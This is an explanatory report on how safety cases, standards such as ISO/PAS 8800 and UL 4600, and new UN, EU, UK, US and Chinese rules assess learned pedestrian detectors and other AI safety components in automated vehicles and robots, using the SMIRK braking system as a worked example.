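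A year without injuries in a small fleet would be weak evidence that its detectors are safe. Suppose that 200 robot cells with learned detectors each run for 4,000 hours in a year and nobody gets hurt. The upper limit on the injury rate is 3.75 per million hours. If one dangerous failure in 100 injures someone, the detectors could be failing dangerously up to 375 times per million hours, while PL d allows one such failure. Logs of missed detections and late stops would reveal that failure rate much sooner than injury records, if a second sensor records the people the detector missed.

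## How is a safety case for a learned component built?

Crash records accumulate only once a machine is in use, so a company needs another way to justify releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and air traffic already require safety cases, and UN rules also require them from manufacturers of automated driving systems.

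### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until each can be settled with a document. Without the argument, a reader cannot tell what evidence is missing. Engineers often draw the claims, argument and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of linked boxes that also shows the assumptions.

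Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases for learned components. It has six stages, each with a template argument that developers fill in. A Swedish project used it to build the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. The team published its software, data and test results, so outsiders can check the argument against them.

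| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence in the SMIRK case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector has the right safety requirements for this car and these roads | Hazard analysis, system description, ODD |
| 2. Requirements | The model's numerical targets capture those requirements | Formal inspection by reviewers |
| 3. Data | The data suit the targets | Data requirements, generation log, automatic checks |
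| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model sensibly | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data it has not seen | Tests by engineers who did not develop it |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its safety requirements in the car | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares the image with the training data and prevents braking if the object looks unfamiliar. The ODD covers only country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

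The hazard analysis found two dangers, a missed pedestrian and needless braking. The team judged that the driver can often make up for a miss by braking, but can do nothing about needless braking. The requirements therefore allow the detector to miss a pedestrian within 50 m in up to 7% of images, but to produce a false detection within 80 m in only 0.1% of images. To limit runs of misses, 99% of five-image sequences must contain at most one miss.

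The weak point is the source of these numbers. The team took its main detection target, 93% within 80 m, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it was good enough, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of collisions.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a better method for a stop-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published it as a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Engineers start with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs the car will encounter. They then use the camera's frame rate to set a target per image. The resulting target is detection in 95% of frames within 80 m, although Hawkins does not show the calculation.

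Hawkins then replaces this target with an average precision of at least 0.90, which is easier for developers to work with but not equivalent. A detector that found 90% of the signs without a false alarm, and never found the rest, would score 0.90 and pass, even though it missed twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Hawkins asks developers to justify the threshold, and they should look for this kind of mismatch when they do.

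### Arguing that the data cover the road

AMLAS and the BSI example set four criteria for data. The images must be relevant to the car and its roads, have accurate labels, contain enough examples of each class, and cover the conditions in which the detector has to work. For the last criterion, Hawkins uses a table of conditions.

| Condition | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
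| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Developers label each image with these values and count the images for each value. In the example, too few of the roughly 52,000 images from German roads showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. This fills the gap in the table, but the safety case now needs evidence that synthetic rain affects the camera image as real rain does.

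Counting one condition at a time also hides missing combinations. A data set may have many images with fog and many with glare but none with both. The six rows allow 1,728 combinations of conditions. Pairing each with the data set's 43 classes of sign gives 74,304, which is more than the number of images. Many combinations cannot occur, but the developers still have to argue which ones matter. Hawkins's list, which is deliberately simplified, also has no row for snow, so the count would not show a shortage of snowy images.

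Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Hawkins relies on trained staff and random checks to limit them. If the checkers find no errors in 300 random labels, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, which is too high to support a claim that the detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians. People who label images also tend to overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians that a network misses, and a test cannot count a miss if the pedestrian has no label.

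SMIRK's simulator labels its images automatically, which avoids most labelling errors. The team used eight simulated figures, including a child and a construction worker, and had each perform 616 movements. The figures in the verification data never appear in the training data, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them.

### From a test result to a collision

The training record explains why the developers chose their network and how they set its confidence threshold. A reviewer can use it to check that they did not tune the threshold on the verification data. The verification data contained 208,884 images, with these results:

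| Measure | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that the complete system met every requirement, but the system's result for runs of misses fails the original limit. The requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, and the system had them in 2.3%. The test report applied a limit of 3%.

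The anomaly detector brought false detections within the limit but caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 m. About 92% of them involved one figure, the construction worker. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the only woman in the verification data rose from 74 to 87. The detector presumably rejected him because no figure in the training data wore work clothes. An object that it rejects once stays rejected, so a single error could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The overall miss rate of 3.2% does not show that the misses were concentrated on one figure. However, none of the four simulated drives with the worker ended in a collision.

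The last step in the safety case connects the detector's performance to the car's behaviour. In 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian, the system recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time and the detector met its requirement, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two drives. In one of them, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. Immediate braking at 6 m/s² would have halved its speed, so the brakes can hardly have acted before the impact.

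This was also the only drive in which a pedestrian headed straight for the car. The team chose its 25 drives from 2,430 combinations, intending every pair of values to appear at least once. But six figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, which 25 drives cannot cover. The case therefore has much better evidence for pedestrians who cross the road than for those who approach the car.

### Monitoring in use

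A safety case depends on assumptions that can stop being true after release. The car's computer may store the network's weights at lower precision than the development machine does, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the final hardware. In the BSI example, the chosen model reached the required score only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The safety case therefore assumes that haze stays within this limit, and the car has to monitor it to avoid relying on the detector in thicker fog.

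Monitoring during operation checks whether the component still meets its requirements and, over months or years, whether those requirements are still the right ones. In a medical example from Paterson and colleagues, doctors using an AI system for prostate cancer encountered a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could diagnose cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Better accuracy on the original test would not have revealed this hazard.

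The safety case also needs evidence that the monitor works. SMIRK's anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 m.

### What each standard adds

The safety case for a learned component starts with the hazard analysis and requirements from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements on every process and product, so it concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project.

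| Standard | What it adds to the case | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electronics and software | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them | First, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements, data life cycle, assurance argument, re-evaluation in use | First, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, independent assessment, indicators to track in use | Third, 2023 |
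| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a complete ADS, with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety in any industry | First, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples to succeed TR 5469 | Planned |

The applicable standards depend on the function. A pedestrian detector needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) leaves out ISO 21448 for a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

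UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, lists many hazards and pitfalls that a safety case must address but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO normally reviews these specifications after three years and must convert them into another type of standard or withdraw them within six.

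### Usage levels and technology classes

Some functional-safety standards forbid AI, and most mature ones do not cover it, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers can use the report to decide how much extra evidence they need. They assign the AI a usage level based on what it does and a technology class based on how far existing methods can assure it.

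| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A detector that stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A tool that writes or checks code |
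| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A robot's movement model that often triggers the scanner |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network that counts finished products |

Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I technology. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to establish them. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A small network with a few numerical inputs might belong to Class I. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes would be at level A1 and, at best, in Class II, so it needs the kind of case described above.

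### What companies do in practice

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the study found no companies formally applying it. One reason is that its requirements are new and likely to change, so companies may have to redo the work they did to comply. Another is that its sequential process, from requirements to design to testing, doesn't suit teams that release software continuously. One interviewee described programmers writing a function first and the systems group analysing its hazards afterwards. Another thought it senseless to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates.

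Frequent updates are a problem for any safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers freeze aircraft software after certification but keep retraining AI systems. Safety engineers could keep the structure of the case and replace only the evidence that an update affects. To do this, they need a record of which evidence depends on which part of the software. Waymo's school bus problem showed how a change in one function can disturb another.

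The interviews also suggest that claims of formal compliance do not reliably reflect practice. One participant said of the older ISO 26262, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is. The SMIRK team's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which makes the evidence harder to trace.

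Other engineers find gaps in ISO/PAS 8800. The standard assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The SMIRK team skipped this step by borrowing a target. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

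### Can a safety case be trusted?

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, sees confirmation bias as a weakness of the whole approach, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The SMIRK case shows signs of this. The 3% limit may be an honest mistake, but someone looking for a reason to reject the system would have been more likely to notice it.

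One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is mainly about general-purpose AI, notes that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected this method. A more modest remedy is to write doubts into the safety case. For example, the SMIRK team could have written "The anomaly detector may reject people in unfamiliar clothes" next to the claim that SMIRK detects pedestrians whatever they look like. The test results support this doubt, so the claim would have to stay open until the team fixed the problem.

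Independent review helps only if the reviewers have no stake in the outcome. The reviewers in SMIRK's formal inspections came from the same organisations as the paper's authors. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but a developer that pays the assessor and chooses what to disclose can still write its safety case mainly to pass.

Most cases also give no figure for how confident a reader should be. If the top claim depends on 20 independent smaller claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 82%. Real claims are rarely independent, and few people can justify a figure such as 99%, so a precise overall figure would be misleading. But the conservative Bayesian method needs a starting confidence, and the required test distance depends heavily on it.

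Simon Burton, a safety engineer, analyses this confidence by separating two kinds of uncertainty rather than reducing it to one number. The first is about the system, such as whether its requirements are right and whether the model meets them. The second, assurance uncertainty, is about the argument and its evidence. A low measured miss rate may reduce uncertainty about the system, but assurance uncertainty stays high if the images do not represent conditions on the road. For SMIRK, another 100,000 images of the same eight figures would add little confidence, while a few hundred images of people in different work clothes could add a lot. The approach helps a team choose its next test, but someone still has to judge when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

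UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which test the safety case after release. Each is a measurement linked to a particular claim, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. For a system like SMIRK, one indicator could be how often a driver brakes hard for an object that the anomaly detector has rejected. If this happened more often than the case predicted, the company would have to correct the system or restrict its use, even if nobody had been hurt. An indicator can only measure events that the car records, so the team has to choose it before deciding what to log.

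Some engineers think the standards separate AI from the rest of the system too sharply. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to other standards. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) accepts that learned components carry risks of their own, but argues that functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety should all start from one description of how the vehicle must behave in traffic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* applies the same statistical methods to learned and conventional components, and treats them differently only where necessary. One such case is guarding against overfitting, when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data.

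The SMIRK collision supports this position. Reviewers of the neural network alone would have found that it recognised the running pedestrian immediately, and reviewers of the brakes alone might have found no fault. A shared requirement, such as the speed to which the car must slow before it hits a pedestrian 20 m away, would have made both teams responsible for the result. They would still need separate methods to find the cause, because inspecting the brake software, for example, does not require a data set of construction workers.

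## What evidence do vehicle regulators accept?

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. There are two versions of the rules, which share most of their technical content.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) belongs to a different treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. Both regulations cover driving systems from Level 3 upwards.

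News reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. It is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force around 30 January 2027, and no car can be approved under it before then. The GTR needed only the June vote, but it has no legal effect in a country that has not adopted it.

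### What a manufacturer has to show

An automated driving system (ADS) must be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper. More specific duties follow from this general standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR), quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, and try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

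No system can be guaranteed never to cause a collision. The manufacturer therefore writes a safety case, which has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable and define the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits.

Relevance is partly a matter of judgement. In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour among its traffic situations, and the experts postponed changing the definition.

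The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents throughout the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Their audits can show that engineers investigate each failure to detect a pedestrian, but can't establish that the car will brake for pedestrians in future.

Test evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that no single method is enough. A late amendment to the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. Authorities can also ask for demonstrations or further tests.

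Each vehicle must record safety-related data. The same amendment requires images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 20 m/s, the car covers 140 m in the first seven seconds, which is enough to show most emergency braking. The 14-second recording is too short to capture some perception failures in full, such as the 16-second miss described earlier.

After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events. One such event is a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the stopped state that a vehicle falls back to. A paper from the engineering society SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that the text does not require a report when the car stops in an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a level crossing would not have to be reported under this heading, although a resulting collision presumably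 would be under another. The working group has postponed this question to its next phase.

Regulators also want measures that give warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two, following distance and time to collision, on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises UN vehicle documents, following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 for telling crashes from normal driving. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

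Crashes are so rare that, even with this score, nearly all alarms would be false. Such a score allows an alarm to catch about 80% of the situations that lead to a crash while going off in about 20% of the others. If one situation in 10,000 leads to a crash, only one alarm in 2,500 is followed by a crash. The measure could still show that a fleet has started to follow other cars more closely after an update.

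### What the rules leave out

The rules set no numerical pass mark for a learned component, such as a maximum number of missed pedestrians, a maximum response time or a minimum fleet mileage before release. They also don't require lidar, a modular design or any other particular technology. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The late amendment replaced provisional values with examples in one of the GTR's tables.

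A manufacturer therefore has to derive its own targets, and the authority has to decide whether the reasoning behind them is sound. The SMIRK team borrowed its main detection target from a guidance document, so it would have to explain why that target was good enough for its car.

A separate guidance document is meant to help authorities reach similar decisions without adding new obligations. The proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers assess a system against the competent and careful driver standard by comparing it with a model of a driver, assessing its behaviour, or combining the two, and it favours none of these approaches. Companies could therefore measure the same standard differently, and authorities could disagree about which measurement to accept.

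Mutual recognition makes such disagreements more important, because a car approved by a lenient authority can be sold in stricter countries. In response to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative confirmed that only the authority granting an approval needs the expertise the regulation requires.

The guidance will also probably arrive late. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force. Britain has also found requirements in the regulation with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Without numerical limits, these gaps leave an authority with little it can enforce against a manufacturer.

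### Machine learning and software updates

The rules are neutral about technology, so a single end-to-end network needs the same kinds of evidence as a modular system. In an October 2026 paper, Japan says that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to see why a system made a decision, reproduce that decision or find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the drafting group to identify the problems first and then decide whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. The group has until January 2029 to submit its proposals.

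A separate UN working group on artificial intelligence is preparing a reference document, due as a formal paper in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). According to a draft paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while customers are driving them. A retrained network is a new version, which developers have to validate and assess again before installing it through the controlled process in UN Regulation No. 156, the rule on software updates.

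Deciding which new versions need a new approval is harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the forum's position that an update must not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. But "significantly" is hard to define for a neural network, because retraining can change all its weights with little effect on its driving, or change only a few and cause a new failure. The forum has listed the threshold as a topic for the next phase of drafting.

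The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company manages its data, training, validation and changes, rather than requiring special tests for AI or approving each updated model again. This suits companies that update their software every few weeks, but it relies on the company to recognise which changes are dangerous. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, began with a seemingly unrelated change. An authority that checks only whether a company has a change process might not notice that the process lacks a necessary test.

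### Who examines the evidence and who can stop the car

| Place | What the company provides | Who examines it before use | Who can stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Management system, safety case, test results | Type-approval authority and its technical experts | Approval and market-surveillance authorities |
| Great Britain, once the new system is running | Type-approval evidence, plus evidence that the car drives safely and legally | Approval authority, then the transport secretary | The regulator of vehicles in use |
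| United States | Its own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards | No federal authority; some states before they issue a permit | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits |
| China, from July 2027 for new types | Evidence of compliance with a mandatory national standard | The industry ministry | The industry ministry and the market regulator |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers automated driving or sets a test for how well a car drives itself. A company can therefore put driving software into an ordinary car without federal review. Unusual hardware, however, can require an exemption from the standards. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by the association of state vehicle authorities, records that Zoox needed one to deploy its purpose-built driverless car, because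 the vehicle's construction does not meet some of the standards.

US states grant permission to operate. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the result as fragmented, with separate rules on testing, deployment, insurance and enforcement. Federal oversight begins mostly after release. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can also investigate defects and order recalls. NHTSA therefore gets evidence from real roads, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

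NHTSA is updating its guidance. In a notice of 31 July 2026, it proposed chapters on subjects including safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and testing, and invited comments until 31 July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

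The United States also voted on the GTR. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote means that each member is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though companies may follow it anyway to sell cars elsewhere.

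The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The March 2026 version on EUR-Lex requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. It also gives manufacturers and authorities parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to this framework soon.

Great Britain is building a three-layer system under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical safety, and will probably draw on the UN regulation. The transport secretary then authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. After that, a regulator monitors safety data and can impose sanctions, while independent investigators examine incidents. The Department for Transport consulted in June 2026 on ten principles for the authorisation stage. One is that automated vehicles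 should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Positive risk balance alone would not ensure this. Another is that any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and obey the rules.

China has moved fastest from the UN draft to a binding national rule. Its standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can't reactivate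 the system until the powertrain has been restarted.

In each of these systems, the company applying for approval may not have written the software, and a carmaker that buys its driving system from a supplier might not know enough to defend the safety case. Britain has therefore raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. But a driving system's safety depends on the rest of the car, including its brakes and sensor positions, far more than a tyre's does, so the system would still need validation in each vehicle. According to the British paper, suppliers might also withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

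### Should regulators set fixed tests?

Supporters of argued safety cases say that fixed tests go out of date and cover too little. NHTSA says in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its own standards specify test inputs and hardware suited to the 1970s or 1980s. Developers can also train a network on a fixed list of traffic situations, so the network may pass every test and still fail when a pedestrian appears from a slightly different direction.

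The Department for Transport also rejects a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small to test one. A rough calculation supports this. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years. The department adds that collision statistics arrive too late to help it decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. These are good reasons not to demand a proven death rate, but regulators could still set numerical limits on braking, missed detections or response times, which engineers can measure before release.

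The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, strongly supports testing. In its comments on draft rules, it argues that an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws. It wants authorities to check this on that country's roads and to confirm that a car recognises when it has crossed a border. It also objects that the draft requires cars to anticipate danger but does not explicitly include this ability in the assessment.

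American federal standards have to be objective, according to Sidley, which suits a system where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A manufacturer can measure a stopping distance to check whether it complies, and NHTSA can repeat the measurement, but neither can measure "unreasonable risk" this way. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), a group of engineers and a lawyer, likewise say that laws need to give developers enough legal certainty, although they warn against overregulation.

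The UN rules let authorities demand tests, and ETSC does not propose to abolish the safety case, so the two sides differ mainly over whether an authority must check a car's behaviour itself or may rely on the manufacturer's evidence. Independent tests seem worth requiring. A few dozen drives chosen by the authority cannot prove that a car is safe, but they can show that a claim is false, and the manufacturer cannot train for them if it does not know them in advance. Even a single drive can reveal a lot, as in the SMIRK case, where the one test with a pedestrian running towards the car ended in a collision at almost full speed.

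Some authorities are already adapting human driving tests. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have developed a list of behaviours to assess, like those a driving examiner would look for. In its work on lane-keeping systems, the Dutch authority RDW defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to start training as an examiner. A driving test can catch bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in work clothes, but cannot assume this of a neural network.

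### Vehicles that rely on V2X

The UN rules do not yet include detailed requirements for cars that depend on messages from other vehicles or roadside units. Connectivity is listed for the next phase, and a separate UN task force plans to meet on 13 January 2027 to discuss how communications could support vehicle control.

Until then, the general requirements apply. If a car needs a roadside unit to detect pedestrians behind a blind corner, its manufacturer should include a working connection in the ODD and show in the safety case that the car can slow down or stop safely when messages are late, wrong or missing. For a platoon, the manufacturer should test the loss of radio during hard braking, when the vehicles have the least room. Approval of the receiving car does not cover the equipment that sends the messages, so the manufacturer also needs evidence about transmitters it does not control.

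Britain has suggested possible requirements for what a car does when it doesn't receive the remote support it expects. A rule that covers only lost connections would not have prevented the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, in which the car received remote support but the answer was wrong. Such a rule also would not protect against a V2X message that arrives on time with a valid signature but gives the wrong position.

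## What evidence is accepted for robots with learned safety functions?

From 20 January 2027, robots sold in the European Union must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and does not cover ordinary cars and lorries, which have their own approval rules. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the design, declares that it meets the safety requirements and attaches the CE mark. For a few categories, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the product first.

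Two of those categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machines with such a system built in. A safety component can be software alone, so a program that detects people and stops a robot could qualify.

*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, lists the permitted procedures. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer checks that production matches the sample. Alternatively, the notified body can approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or examine every unit.

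Under the regulation, a learning machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it may not change its own settings if the change could be dangerous. The manufacturer must make the machine record data on its safety decisions and log each new version of its safety software. The decision data must remain available for a year, and the record of each software version for five years.

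The regulation also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. Read literally, this rules out every learned person detector, because each will sometimes miss someone. When current technology cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the design to come as close as possible, but it doesn't specify what miss rate would be close enough.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

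Most neural networks in machines do not learn after sale, because developers fix the weights after training and install the same version in every unit. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so lawyers and engineers disagree about whether it includes these networks.

*Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation by the lawyers Launer and Karrasch (2026), excludes systems that no longer develop after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, includes them, arguing that the risk comes from learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from this wider reading, which costs manufacturers more.

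The regulation's preamble exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and that only carries out certain programmed functions. It is unclear whether this covers a frozen network, which cannot learn but uses rules for recognising a person that nobody programmed. Gorenflos López places such cases between two extremes and suggests that official guidance might clarify them.

The lawyers' reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a network with fixed weights does not evolve, but Intertek's fits the purpose of the rule better. The regulation reserves compulsory assessment for serious risks where, for example, standards are missing or methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and both are true of a person detector with fixed weights. The lawyers' narrower reading would also leave almost nothing in the category, because a detector that kept learning at work could hardly comply with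 the ban on dangerous changes to its own settings.

The dispute matters more for some manufacturers than for others. Devices that detect people are already on a second list. Their manufacturers can avoid assessment by a notified body only by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has recognised as a way to comply.

| Product with a frozen person detector | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
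|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover the device |
| Detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | Notified body, for the detector | Manufacturer alone |

According to *Inside the Machinery Expert Group meeting*, a report by the British construction-equipment association CEA, harmonised standards do not fully cover AI-based safety functions. A company that sells a learned detector separately will therefore probably need a notified body under either reading. The dispute mainly affects robot makers that develop their own detectors.

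### What the official guidance covers

Notified bodies publish recommendation sheets so that they treat similar cases alike. The May 2026 collection is the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Under Sheet 00.513, if a machine has a built-in self-evolving safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine. The sheet does not specify whether a frozen model counts as such a system.

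That division of work could leave some failures undetected. A notified body might confirm that a detector finds people within 0.2 seconds, while the manufacturer underestimates how long the arm takes to stop with a heavy load. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the complete stopping function, even if the notified body's certificate covers only part of it.

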